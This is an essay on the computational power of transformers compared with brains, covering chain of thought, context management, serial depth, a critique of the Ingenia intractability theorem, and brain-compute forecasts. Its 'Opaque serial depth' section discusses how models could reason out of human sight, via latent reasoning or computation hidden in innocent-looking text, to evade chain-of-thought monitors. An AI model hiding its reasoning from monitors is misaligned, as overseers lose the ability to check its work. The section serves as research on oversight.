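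A circuit of polynomial size can still be too large for a brain. Feldman and colleagues point out that the eye has more than a million output cells. If vision needed a unit for every pair of these cells, it would take over 10¹² units, more than ten times the number of neurons in the brain.

Connectionists first used the hundred-step rule against theories that describe thinking as the manipulation of symbols. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that it rules out only the absurd idea that the brain runs a symbolic program the way an electronic computer does. Chater and Oaksford reply that the rule still severely limits which algorithms are plausible. The philosopher Ron Mallon objects in his lecture notes that the number of steps depends on what counts as a step, since printing a document takes one click from the user but many operations from the computer. He adds that a symbolic machine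 could also work in parallel.

These are good reasons not to use the rule against all symbolic theories. They don't affect the comparison with transformers, because that comparison counts neural steps and already allows any amount of parallel work.

### Chain of thought

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* says that its theorem doesn't apply to a transformer that takes its own earlier output as input. Language models normally do this. After each forward pass, the system adds the new token to the text and runs the network again, so the result of the last layer goes back into the first. Chain of thought, the intermediate text a model generates before it answers, therefore adds depth with every token.

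For PARITY on the string 1011, a model can write ODD, ODD, EVEN, ODD. To choose each word, it needs only the previous word and the next bit. In the swap task, it can write the current order after every swap. A thousand swaps then take a thousand short entries, each requiring little depth.

The same approach works for any Turing machine. At each step, the model writes down the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. To read the current cell, the model uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote there. Strobl and colleagues report a 2024 theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers can simulate T steps of a Turing machine using a number of tokens proportional to T, if precision grows as the logarithm of n + T.

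If the number of tokens is polynomial in the length of the input, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P. They can't solve more, because an ordinary program can calculate each forward pass in polynomial time, and there are only polynomially many passes. With no limit on the number of tokens, transformers can recognise everything a Turing machine can, according to a 2021 result by Pérez and colleagues.

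The argument that language models can't match people therefore fails at its last step, because the TC0 limit applies to each token rather than to a long answer as a whole. But the theorems show only that suitable weights exist, so a trained model might still use its tokens badly. Its errors also build up unless it checks its work, as they do for people working on paper.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is evidence that AI systems can sustain long chains of reasoning, since the steps of a proof depend on earlier ones. But such results come from whole systems that can write as much as they need, so they don't show that a single forward pass can compute anything outside TC0.

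### Fixed models and growing families

The theorem about P describes a family of transformers whose precision increases with the length of the run. The window, the amount of text the network can read at once, also has to grow, because each new token can attend to all the earlier ones. A real language model has fixed precision and a fixed window.

*Position* calls such a family the scaling-family setting and contrasts it with a fixed system, in which one model with one window handles inputs of every length. Building a larger transformer for each input length doesn't make any one transformer Turing-complete, just as building a larger circuit for each length doesn't make any one circuit universal. In all the scaling-family papers that *Position* reviews, the window changes with the length of the input or the computation, and only two keep the precision constant.

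A fixed system consists of the transformer, a rule for choosing the next token from the probabilities, and a context manager. The context manager decides what the transformer reads once the text no longer fits in the window. *Position* proves that different context managers can give the same transformer very different computing power.

When the context window is almost full, some systems replace its contents with a short summary and then read more of the text. Commands in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI do something similar. Everything such a system retains from the earlier text has to fit in the window, so the system uses a constant amount of memory and has no more power than a finite automaton. It cannot recognise palindromes of every length or check every claim of the form x + y = z, however long it runs.

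The automaton may still have a vast number of states. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, a window of 128,000 tokens can have 10^640,000 different contents. As with a laptop, having finitely many states rules out little in practice. The five-object task, which seemed to put language models at a disadvantage, needs only 120 states. Even with summarising, the weakest kind of context management, a model could follow the swaps indefinitely by keeping the current order as its summary, as long as it can take one swap at a time.

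In a system that appends, the model reads a window of tokens at the front of the text, and the context manager then deletes the first token and adds the model's new token at the end. The text never gets longer than the input, but the model can go through it many times, rewriting it on each pass. This gives the system the same power as a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of its input, even with a window of only two tokens.

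A language model can reach the full power of a Turing machine only if its memory can grow. One way is to let the model add two tokens for each one that the context manager deletes. Another is to let it read from and write to an external memory. *Position* cites a 2023 paper by Dale Schuurmans in which a real language model carried out every single-step operation of a Turing-complete language. Schuurmans tested this experimentally and did not prove how a transformer performs the operations.

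A system's Turing-completeness may also not depend on its language model. If the context manager can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete with any transformer, even a useless one.

The three kinds of system roughly correspond to a person with different amounts of paper.

| Context management | Memory | Computing power | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise old text | Constant | At most a finite automaton | Someone working in their head |
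| Delete from the front and append at the end | Proportional to the input | A Turing machine with that much tape | Someone who can erase and reuse only the paper the question is on |
| Read and write an external memory | Unlimited | A Turing machine | Someone with unlimited paper |

The comparison isn't exact, partly because a person's synapses change during the work, while a fixed system's weights stay the same. But it suggests comparing a person working in their head to a model that has only its context window, and a person using paper to a model with an external memory. The argument from TC0 instead compares a person who has plenty of time, and perhaps paper, to a model that has to answer in a single token.

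### Inherently serial problems

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, propose that progress on many important problems requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computing power. They illustrate this with sudoku. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors help much more with the easy ones, because each blank in the hard puzzle depends on the others.

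They call a problem parallel if it can be solved by threshold circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows no faster than some fixed power of log n. Any other problem is inherently serial. By this definition, tracking five objects is a parallel problem, because a depth of around log n is enough. The hypothesis therefore concerns problems that need much more depth.

One example is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. If these are 111, 100 or 000, the cell becomes 0, and otherwise it becomes 1. Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine, and predicting a cell's value n rows later is P-complete, so if there were a fast parallel method for this prediction, there would be one for every problem in P. Most researchers think that is false, so there is probably no general way to skip most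 of the rows.

Liu and colleagues also include the motion of many colliding particles, decisions that depend on earlier decisions, and mathematical questions. Video prediction can become serial for a similar reason. If a ball rolls behind a box, a model that hasn't tracked it has to work through everything the ball may have hit since it was last visible.

A single pass through a transformer can't solve the general forms of these problems, if the usual assumptions are right. Recurrent networks, networks that repeat their layers, and transformers with chain of thought may be able to. Diffusion models may not compute serially, even though they improve a whole output over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network used in each round is in TC0, the whole model is also in TC0, even with infinitely many rounds.

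Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis has important limits. It is about worst cases, so a parallel method might solve most examples that occur in practice. A parallel method might also find an approximate answer that is good enough. For problems harder than those in P, the amount of computation matters more than whether it is serial.

Because of these limits, it is risky to use the hypothesis to predict that a model will fail at a particular job. A mathematician doesn't have to answer every possible question, and a goalkeeper doesn't need to calculate the position of every particle in the ball. The hypothesis better supports the prediction that, if a task has no shortcut, adding steps will help more than enlarging the network without adding layers.

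### Opaque serial depth

If a language model has to write down any long reasoning, people can read it and look for signs of unwanted behaviour. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much serial computation a model can do without writing anything readable.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation between points that people can interpret, such as tokens. This length is the depth of the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the operations in a known implementation, which gives an upper bound.

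Each operation can combine at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two steps. The first step adds two pairs at the same time, and the second adds their sums. In one example, a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a depth of 9: two steps for the first hidden layer, four for the second and three for the output.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues made the same calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, with the longest text that each can read.

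| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Longer texts add very little depth, since doubling the length adds only 20 steps in the largest model.

We can estimate the depth of a glance in roughly the same way. A threshold neuron with 10,000 inputs needs one step to multiply them by their weights, 14 to add up the results and one to compare the sum with the threshold. A glance that takes a hundred neural steps therefore has a depth of about 1,600. Real neurons probably do more than threshold gates, which would raise this estimate, and the numbers for Gemma are only upper bounds. Even so, one forward pass may well have a greater depth than a glance.

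A person can also keep thinking without speaking. At the same rate, a brain would exceed a depth of 11,662 in about four seconds, and nobody can read its intermediate states. A language model, by contrast, has to produce a token after each forward pass.

Other designs would let models do more reasoning that people can't see. A recurrent network passes its internal state from one token to the next, so its opaque depth grows with the length of the text. Some researchers have proposed latent chain of thought, in which a model feeds its internal activity back into itself instead of writing tokens. If people couldn't interpret that activity, 1,000 such steps in the largest Gemma model could have an opaque depth of nearly 12 million. If a model had a permanent memory that people couldn't read, its size and the length of its text would not limit its opaque depth.

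Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may have less serial depth than other models. An automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the first model had 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, so the use of experts may not explain the whole difference.

A low opaque depth doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning is honest or complete. The measure depends on a judgement about what people can interpret, and a transformer could in principle learn to hide a computation in innocent-looking text. In tests that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, language models that needed chain of thought to do a task had difficulty hiding their behaviour from a monitor that read their reasoning. This is some evidence that the text is informative for now, but more training aimed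 only at correct answers could make it less informative.

### What faster steps might allow

Machines can also have the advantage in serial depth. Feldman and colleagues noted in 1987 that electronic components switch about a million times faster than neurons. Over seventy years, a brain with 10-millisecond steps takes about 2.2 × 10¹¹ steps. A processor that does three billion operations a second performs that many operations in 73 seconds. However, each of the processor's steps is a single operation, while billions of neurons can act in each step of the brain.

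On a serial task, this can make a large difference. Suppose a network had a group of neurons for each cell of Rule 110 and updated a whole row every 10 milliseconds. It would take 10 seconds to reach row 1,000. Each cell in that row depends on about a million earlier cell values, so a laptop that updated a billion cells per second, one after another, would compute one such cell in about a millisecond.

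Machines might therefore be able to use algorithms that brains cannot. For example, an image-recognition algorithm might need far fewer operations in total but take 1,000 steps in sequence. At 5 milliseconds a step, a brain would need five seconds to run it, which is too slow for an animal that has to notice a predator. Natural selection would not have favoured such an algorithm, despite its efficiency.

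Nobody has discovered such an algorithm, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. AI researchers took the idea of neural networks partly from the brain, so they haven't searched independently of evolution's solution. Recognising images may not benefit from long sequences of steps. This is harder to believe about planning and reasoning, where people already find fast serial computers useful.

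Having too few steps can also increase the memory a computation needs. If a chip had to return the sine of any number within two clock cycles, it might need an enormous table of stored answers. With ten cycles, it could first remove multiples of 2π and use a much smaller table. With a few hundred, it could calculate the sine from a formula and need no table. Some of the brain's neurons and synapses may similarly be needed only because the brain has time for so few steps. If so, a faster machine could do the same work with fewer parts.

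The main reason for doubt is that serial hardware is inefficient. Adding transistors to a chip speeds up parallel work much more than serial work. A general-purpose processor with tens of billions of transistors has a few dozen cores, while a graphics processor of similar size has tens of thousands of simple arithmetic units and a clock that isn't much slower. Moving data also takes energy, and on a flat chip the typical distance data travels grows with the square root of the amount of memory. A brain avoids much of this movement because its synapses both store information and take part in the computation. A serial algorithm with fewer operations could still use more energy if it had to keep fetching data from distant memory.

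But energy and the need to react quickly both shaped the brain. Because neurons are slow, an animal can react quickly only if the computation is shallow, even when a deeper one would use less energy or memory. The brain's design is therefore weak evidence about which algorithms are best for hardware with fast steps.

Engineers also don't have to make the whole machine serial. Liu and colleagues cite Amdahl's law, under which the serial part of a program limits how much parallel hardware can speed it up. If a tenth of the running time is serial, no number of parallel processors can make the program more than ten times faster. A large parallel processor could therefore benefit from a small, fast serial one that handles only that tenth. A language model that calls an ordinary program to multiply two long numbers already works this way.

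## The claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

A transformer that writes out its steps can in principle carry out any efficient procedure, but training still has to find the right weights. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that no learning method can produce a human-like mind in a realistic amount of time.

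They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so they agree that a program that behaves like a person could exist. But they claim that finding one from data is infeasible, and they quote Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

The claimed proof involves an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

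A situation is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is a string of m bits. In each situation, only some behaviours are appropriate. Ingenia receives a number K and has to find a program of at most K bits that chooses an appropriate behaviour slightly more often than random guessing. For example, if behaviours have 8 bits and four of the 256 are appropriate, guessing succeeds 1.6% of the time. The program has to beat the success rate of guessing by a margin ε(n), and Ingenia's method has to find such a program with probability at least δ(n).

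Both quantities can be tiny, because they only have to be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/nᵈ for some constant d once n is large enough. With n = 10,000 and d = 3, this lower bound is one in a trillion.

The programs can belong to any class that includes feedforward networks, logic circuits or finite automata. Van Rooij and colleagues think a Turing-complete class would be more realistic, because people can in principle think infinitely many thoughts and, with pen and paper, compute anything computable. But their proof doesn't require Turing completeness. They also let Ingenia limit the search to programs that run in polynomial time, so the difficulty can't come from the AI being slow to run.

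The paper's definitions treat cognition as an ability to deal with an unlimited range of situations, an idealisation like Chomsky's competence. They measure difficulty by what happens as n grows, and a candidate mind by the length of its program. This last choice matters a great deal for the proof.

### The Ingenia theorem

The Ingenia theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that no method solves it in polynomial time. Van Rooij and colleagues describe this as proven, but the result depends on the assumption that fast randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in NP. Most researchers believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

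The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each example consists of an n-bit string x and a single bit y. A solver receives examples and a number k, along with a promise that one of two cases holds:

- **Perfect:** some fast program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x.
- **Chance:** no program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with probability above ½ + 2 to the power of −n¹⁻ᶜ, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

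With n = 10,000 and c = ½, the extra term in the second case is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so such programs do essentially no better than a coin toss. In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which case holds is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
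2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and set K equal to k.
3. Run M many times, test each program it produces on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program beats a coin toss by a non-negligible margin, answer "Perfect". Otherwise, answer "Chance".

In the Perfect case, a good program exists, so each run of M has a non-negligible chance of finding one, and enough runs make success almost certain. In the Chance case, no program of the permitted length can pass the test. The procedure therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time, which contradicts Hirahara's result under the standard assumption.

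Polynomial time is acceptable in a proof, but nobody could carry out this procedure. With n = 10,000 and both margins at one in a trillion, step 3 takes around 10¹² runs, and each test needs around 10²⁴ examples.

### Human data and arbitrary data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a gap in the second step. M is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it examples that may have nothing to do with people. If M could learn from human behaviour but failed on those examples, there would be no contradiction.

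The proof does work if M has to learn from every distribution that a fast program can sample from. The paper's appendix requires this, since M must succeed regardless of the distribution. But the theorem then shows only that no method can learn everything, which Guerzhoy notes is well known and traces to Valiant's 1984 work. Learning theory usually sets the same standard, requiring a learner to learn every function in a class on every distribution of examples, as Hirahara and Nanashima explain in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*.

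Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of that type are NP-complete. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is NP-complete, but there is a fast method for formulas in which every clause has at most two terms. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. For example, chess moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images have regularities that random pixels lack.

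He also shows that the proof would apply to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels", every step stays the same, so learning to classify these photographs should be intractable too, but neural networks have done it since 2012. The same argument would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether an image is brighter than average grey.

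Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that ImageNet is a fixed task, while human perception has to deal with anything, and Guerzhoy agrees that image recognition in general is unsolved. Van Rooij and colleagues' paper distinguishes tasks with a fixed problem space from general abilities, but the proof never uses this distinction.

The theorem's standard for success is also so low that a one-line program meets it if D is ordinary human conversation, yet Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet it. Suppose behaviours are typed replies of 20 characters, chosen from 26 letters and a space, which gives about 4 × 10²⁸ possible replies. Even if 10¹⁵ of them were appropriate in any given situation, random typing would produce an appropriate one only about once in 40 trillion attempts. A program that always replies "tell me more" would do far better.

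A learning method can also suit one kind of data especially well. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, whose design makes it good at learning from natural images. Children are an even more relevant example, because they learn to behave like people with a limited head start from the genome. If cognition is computation, as the paper assumes, a child's brain runs a feasible learning method for human behaviour. Nobody knows how to write that method down, and children learn by acting as well as by watching. But the paper lets Ingenia use any conceivable method, so its argument can't rely on the difficulty of finding the right one.

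Guerzhoy doesn't claim that learning human-level AI is feasible. A correct proof that it isn't would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to show that no learning method suits that behaviour. Replacing worst-case hardness with average-case hardness wouldn't be enough, because average-case results aren't specific to the data that people produce. For example, Hirahara and Nanashima's *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* studies when it is hard on average to estimate how short a program for some data can be.

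### Programs shorter than their inputs

A detail of Hirahara's theorem weakens the argument further. In the Perfect case, the program that always predicts y computes the parity of some subset of the input bits. Hirahara notes that a learner can easily find a subset that fits the data by solving linear equations, but deciding whether any such rule has a short program is hard.

A program can store the subset as a list with one bit for each input bit, which takes n bits plus a few instructions. If K is slightly larger than n, Ingenia can use this list, and the problem becomes easy. If the equations have no solution, the answer must be "Chance". So the hard instances must have K below roughly n, which means the program for the whole mind must be shorter than the description of a single situation.

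Real AI systems are far outside this range. A language model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹² bits. A context window of 128,000 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, holds about 2.1 million bits, so the model is about 750,000 times as long as its longest input. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia can buy more memory and work with a larger K. In Hirahara's examples, a little more memory would solve the problem.

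Some patterns are still hard to learn even when programs can be long. Hirahara notes that Valiant had already derived the hardness of learning from cryptographic assumptions, without limiting program length. If a good cipher with a secret key produces the answers, no practical method can learn to predict them. A better version of the Ingenia theorem could start from a cryptographic assumption, but it would then need to show that human behaviour contains something like such a cipher.

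### Do people carry out arbitrary algorithms?

One could connect human behaviour with ciphers by saying that people can carry out any algorithm. Human data would then include the outputs of arbitrary programs, some of which would be impossible to learn.

Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this without pen and paper. If the training data include what they write down, each step may be easy to learn. Otherwise, the problem may be hard but uninteresting. For instance, a person can encrypt a message with a one-time pad, which is a random secret key as long as the message. Nobody can predict the result without the key, so an AI's failure to predict it is not evidence about its intelligence.

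People may also carry out only algorithms that are close to known ones. Guerzhoy points out that the learning problem would probably be tractable if the training data contained Python code for all these algorithms, although nobody has written code that produces human behaviour in general.

Another reply draws on the idea of a universal machine. If a situation includes the instructions for an algorithm, the learner doesn't need to know that algorithm in advance. It only needs to learn to follow instructions, which Minsky's small universal machine does with very few rules. Prediction is hard when the instructions are hidden in someone's head, but other people can't make those predictions either, so human-level AI doesn't need to.

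### From "intractable" to "astronomical"

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that AI-by-Learning may be solvable for trivially simple situations, but they say that scaling up to human complexity would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

The theorem doesn't imply this, even for arbitrary data. Under the standard assumption, NP-hardness means that the worst-case time eventually grows faster than any power of n. This still allows a method that takes 2 to the power of n⁰·⁰¹ steps, which is about two steps when n is a million. That method would reach 10²⁰ steps only when n was about 10¹⁸².

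The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or people. This is too strong, since Stockmeyer and Meyer's theorem sets a practical limit at a specific input length, although the Ingenia theorem gives no such length.

Asymptotic intractability isn't well defined for a single brain-sized system. If n and D are fixed, one possible "method" prints the right program without looking at any data, just as advice can contain an answer that nobody knows how to find.

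The claim about data has even less support. Hirahara's reduction needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the program. Finding a short program is hard because of the computation required, not the number of examples.

A counterargument in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) has the same problem with fixed sizes. Guerzhoy argues that physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, so if producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. But evolution produced people only once, and a single event has no growth rate. Evolution also didn't have to match a given set of behaviours. The history of life is good evidence that nature can produce minds, but it doesn't show how the computation needed for learning grows with n.

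The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that astronomical resources are needed. The claim might still be true for another reason, such as a shortage of good data or a flaw in current training methods, but it would need separate evidence.

### The case for a worst-case analysis

Van Rooij and colleagues want a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem, so they make Ingenia's job as easy as they can. If even Ingenia can't succeed, real engineers, who have messy data and imperfect methods, should do worse. Guerzhoy replies that the paper makes the problem easier in several ways but harder in another, because Ingenia's method has to work on every distribution. The result is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem.

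Their other reason concerns the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed needs a fast procedure that provably finds its target. The theorem is supposed to show that no such procedure exists.

This is a fair response to someone who claims a mathematical guarantee, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI is inevitable. But most people who make predictions about technology don't claim a guarantee. Airlines schedule their crews every day even though the general scheduling problem is NP-hard, and they can reasonably expect to succeed tomorrow without proof that their software handles every possible timetable.

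Van Rooij and colleagues also move from denying a guarantee to predicting failure. They say that any AI system comes either from a tractable procedure or from a longer one that someone cut short, so it must fail to solve the intractable problem. But a procedure that fails on some distributions may still succeed on the one that matters. Their argument that engineers can't build a mind piece by piece has the same gap. They say that if people could feasibly learn all the parts and combine them, the whole would be feasible to learn, which they say the theorem forbids. But the theorem doesn't rule out feasible learning from human data.

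Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, restate the conclusion more strongly, saying that the Sun will die before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning. The Sun has about five billion years left, and the proof gives no way to calculate a time of that kind. They also call present systems "decoys" that seem like human minds but fail careful tests.

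The article's main text relies on the 2024 theorem without answering Guerzhoy, whose critique has also appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply. Guerzhoy discusses one possible defence, which he finds in their paper and in a social media post by van Rooij, that the theorem covers only distributions that a fast program can sample from. He answers that these still include a vast number of distributions that resemble no human behaviour.

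Much of the 2026 article doesn't depend on the theorem. It warns psychologists against replacing human participants with AI systems or treating a system that predicts behaviour as an explanation of it, which would still be reasonable advice if human-level AI arrived next year. An AI system could predict what people do without explaining it, just as a tide table predicts high water without explaining why tides occur. Van Rooij told Radboud University that good science is slow and that researchers can't use AI as a cheat code.

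### What AI systems in 2026 show

In the Ingenia theorem, van Rooij and colleagues prove only that no fast method learns from every distribution. So no AI system can refute the theorem by succeeding on mathematics, conversation or any other particular kind of data, but the theorem also gives no reason to expect failure on any of them.

Van Rooij and colleagues draw predictions from the theorem that are easier to compare with experience. They predict that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however much the systems improve. This means little, because a program that erred in only one of every billion 1,000-bit situations would still be wrong in about 10²⁹² of them, and so would an equally reliable person.

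The paper also predicts that AI systems will be "off by light-years" from human behaviour. The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI released in September is strong evidence that trained systems can do demanding intellectual work, but much weaker evidence that they behave like people, since very few people could produce such a proof. The paper treats "human-like" and "human-level" as one goal, but a system can match or outperform people at a task without imitating them, as chess programs do. Developers also train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which doesn't require examples of what a person would do.

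To test whether AI systems are human-like, researchers would have to compare their answers and mistakes with people's, including in unfamiliar situations. Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies in which apparent similarities disappeared under stricter tests, and these studies support their view better than the theorem does. But they say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. Unless they specify in advance which tests would be enough, no result could count against their view.

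## Brain models in forecasts of AI

The Ingenia theorem does not imply that human-level AI needs any particular amount of computation. Forecasters have tried to estimate that amount from the brain, and which quantity they estimate depends on how they model the brain. In the circuit model, they can count gates, or the pulses that pass through synapses each second, which gives the computing speed needed to run an equivalent program. They can use the genome to estimate how long a program must be to grow or train a mind, a lifetime of learning to estimate how much computation training takes, and evolution to estimate how much computation it takes to find a good learner.

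The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the total computation used in training is measured in FLOP.

Early forecasts, such as those of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, relied mainly on computing speed. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) reports that Kurzweil expected computers to match the brain's power by 2020 and AI to reach human level by 2030, since the software would take longer. Training a network also takes far more computation than running it. The image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify an image, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

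### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives the most thorough estimate of the brain's speed. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can, and consulted more than 30 experts.

His main approach, the mechanistic method, estimates the cost of imitating the signals between cells. For signals at synapses, the calculation is short:

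1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ pulses arrive at synapses every second.
3. Imitating the effect of one pulse takes between 1 and 100 FLOP.
4. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

The low figure in step 3 assumes that a pulse only adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. The high figure allows for more complicated effects. One researcher, for example, assigns 40 FLOP to the rise and fall of a synapse's effect over about 20 milliseconds.

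The firing rate in step 2 is lower than in many older estimates, which assumed up to 100 pulses a second. Carlsmith bases the lower rate mostly on the brain's energy supply. He cites a 2003 calculation that an average of 1.8 pulses a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

He also counts a synapse only when it receives a pulse, whereas an unrolled circuit has a wire for every synapse at every time step. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, before counting the FLOP in each update.

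A brain model must also calculate whether each neuron fires, and the amount of computation this takes depends heavily on how the neuron is modelled. A simple model that adds up inputs until they reach a threshold takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP per second for each neuron, or around 10¹⁵ for 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes about a million per neuron, or 10¹⁷ for the whole brain. Some deep networks that predict the output of single neurons, including the one that Beniaguev, Segev and London trained, take 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ per neuron. If every neuron needed such a network, the total would be 10¹⁸ to 10²¹.

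Carlsmith compares these results with those of three other methods. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up the computation that job requires to the whole brain. Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes a billion calculations a second, which gave him 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.

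The limit method uses Landauer's principle, the physical principle that erasing one bit of information requires a minimum energy. The brain runs on 20 watts, so it can erase at most roughly 10²² bits a second. If imitating each erasure takes no more than one FLOP, 10²² FLOP per second would be enough. The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information between their parts. The research project AI Impacts used it to estimate 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, but Carlsmith says he hasn't checked such estimates.

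He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is an under 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are personal judgements. He is not a neuroscientist, and he says that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

### What an operation count leaves out

Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough, not the minimum required. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough to build another. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

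The estimate also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. Memory and data movement can matter more than arithmetic. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the synaptic strengths in one large brain simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. A FLOP count also counts a trillion operations in parallel the same as a trillion in sequence, although the two can solve different problems in the same time.

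Most importantly, the count assumes that the right software exists. By 2020, one AI chip costing about $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and the Nvidia H100, released in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, a single chip is now fast enough to match a brain, but it would still need the right software to do so.

It is also hard to know which biological details the program would have to imitate. Researchers have had a map of the tiny nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Jonas and Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and change everything. They found structure in the data but couldn't work out how the chip processed information.

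People who expect these details to matter make higher estimates. Dettmers estimated 10²¹ FLOP per second, mostly because he attributed much more computation to dendrites and other mechanisms inside neurons. He concluded that human-level AI was out of reach for this century. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* replies that how much computation a brain-like algorithm needs is still an open question, since a program that does the same job may not need to copy those mechanisms.

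### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work in a 2020 forecast of "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, and when someone could afford it. She announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she described her numbers as "very much in flux".

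She answered the first question with several "biological anchors", each based on a different idea of what it took to produce a human mind. The table gives rounded medians and weights from a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI. A "subjective second" is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
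| Lifetime | Training costs about as much as a brain's activity from birth to age 32, with adjustments | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like speed, and 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds per data point | 10³² | 65% for all three neural network anchors |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with a million to a billion seconds | 10³⁷ | |
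| Genome | Brain-like speed, and as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Training costs as much as all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The neural network anchors start from Carlsmith's question about speed. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would do about as much computation per subjective second as a brain, and would have as many parameters as networks that run at that speed usually have. She then used measured trends in machine learning to estimate how much data it would need.

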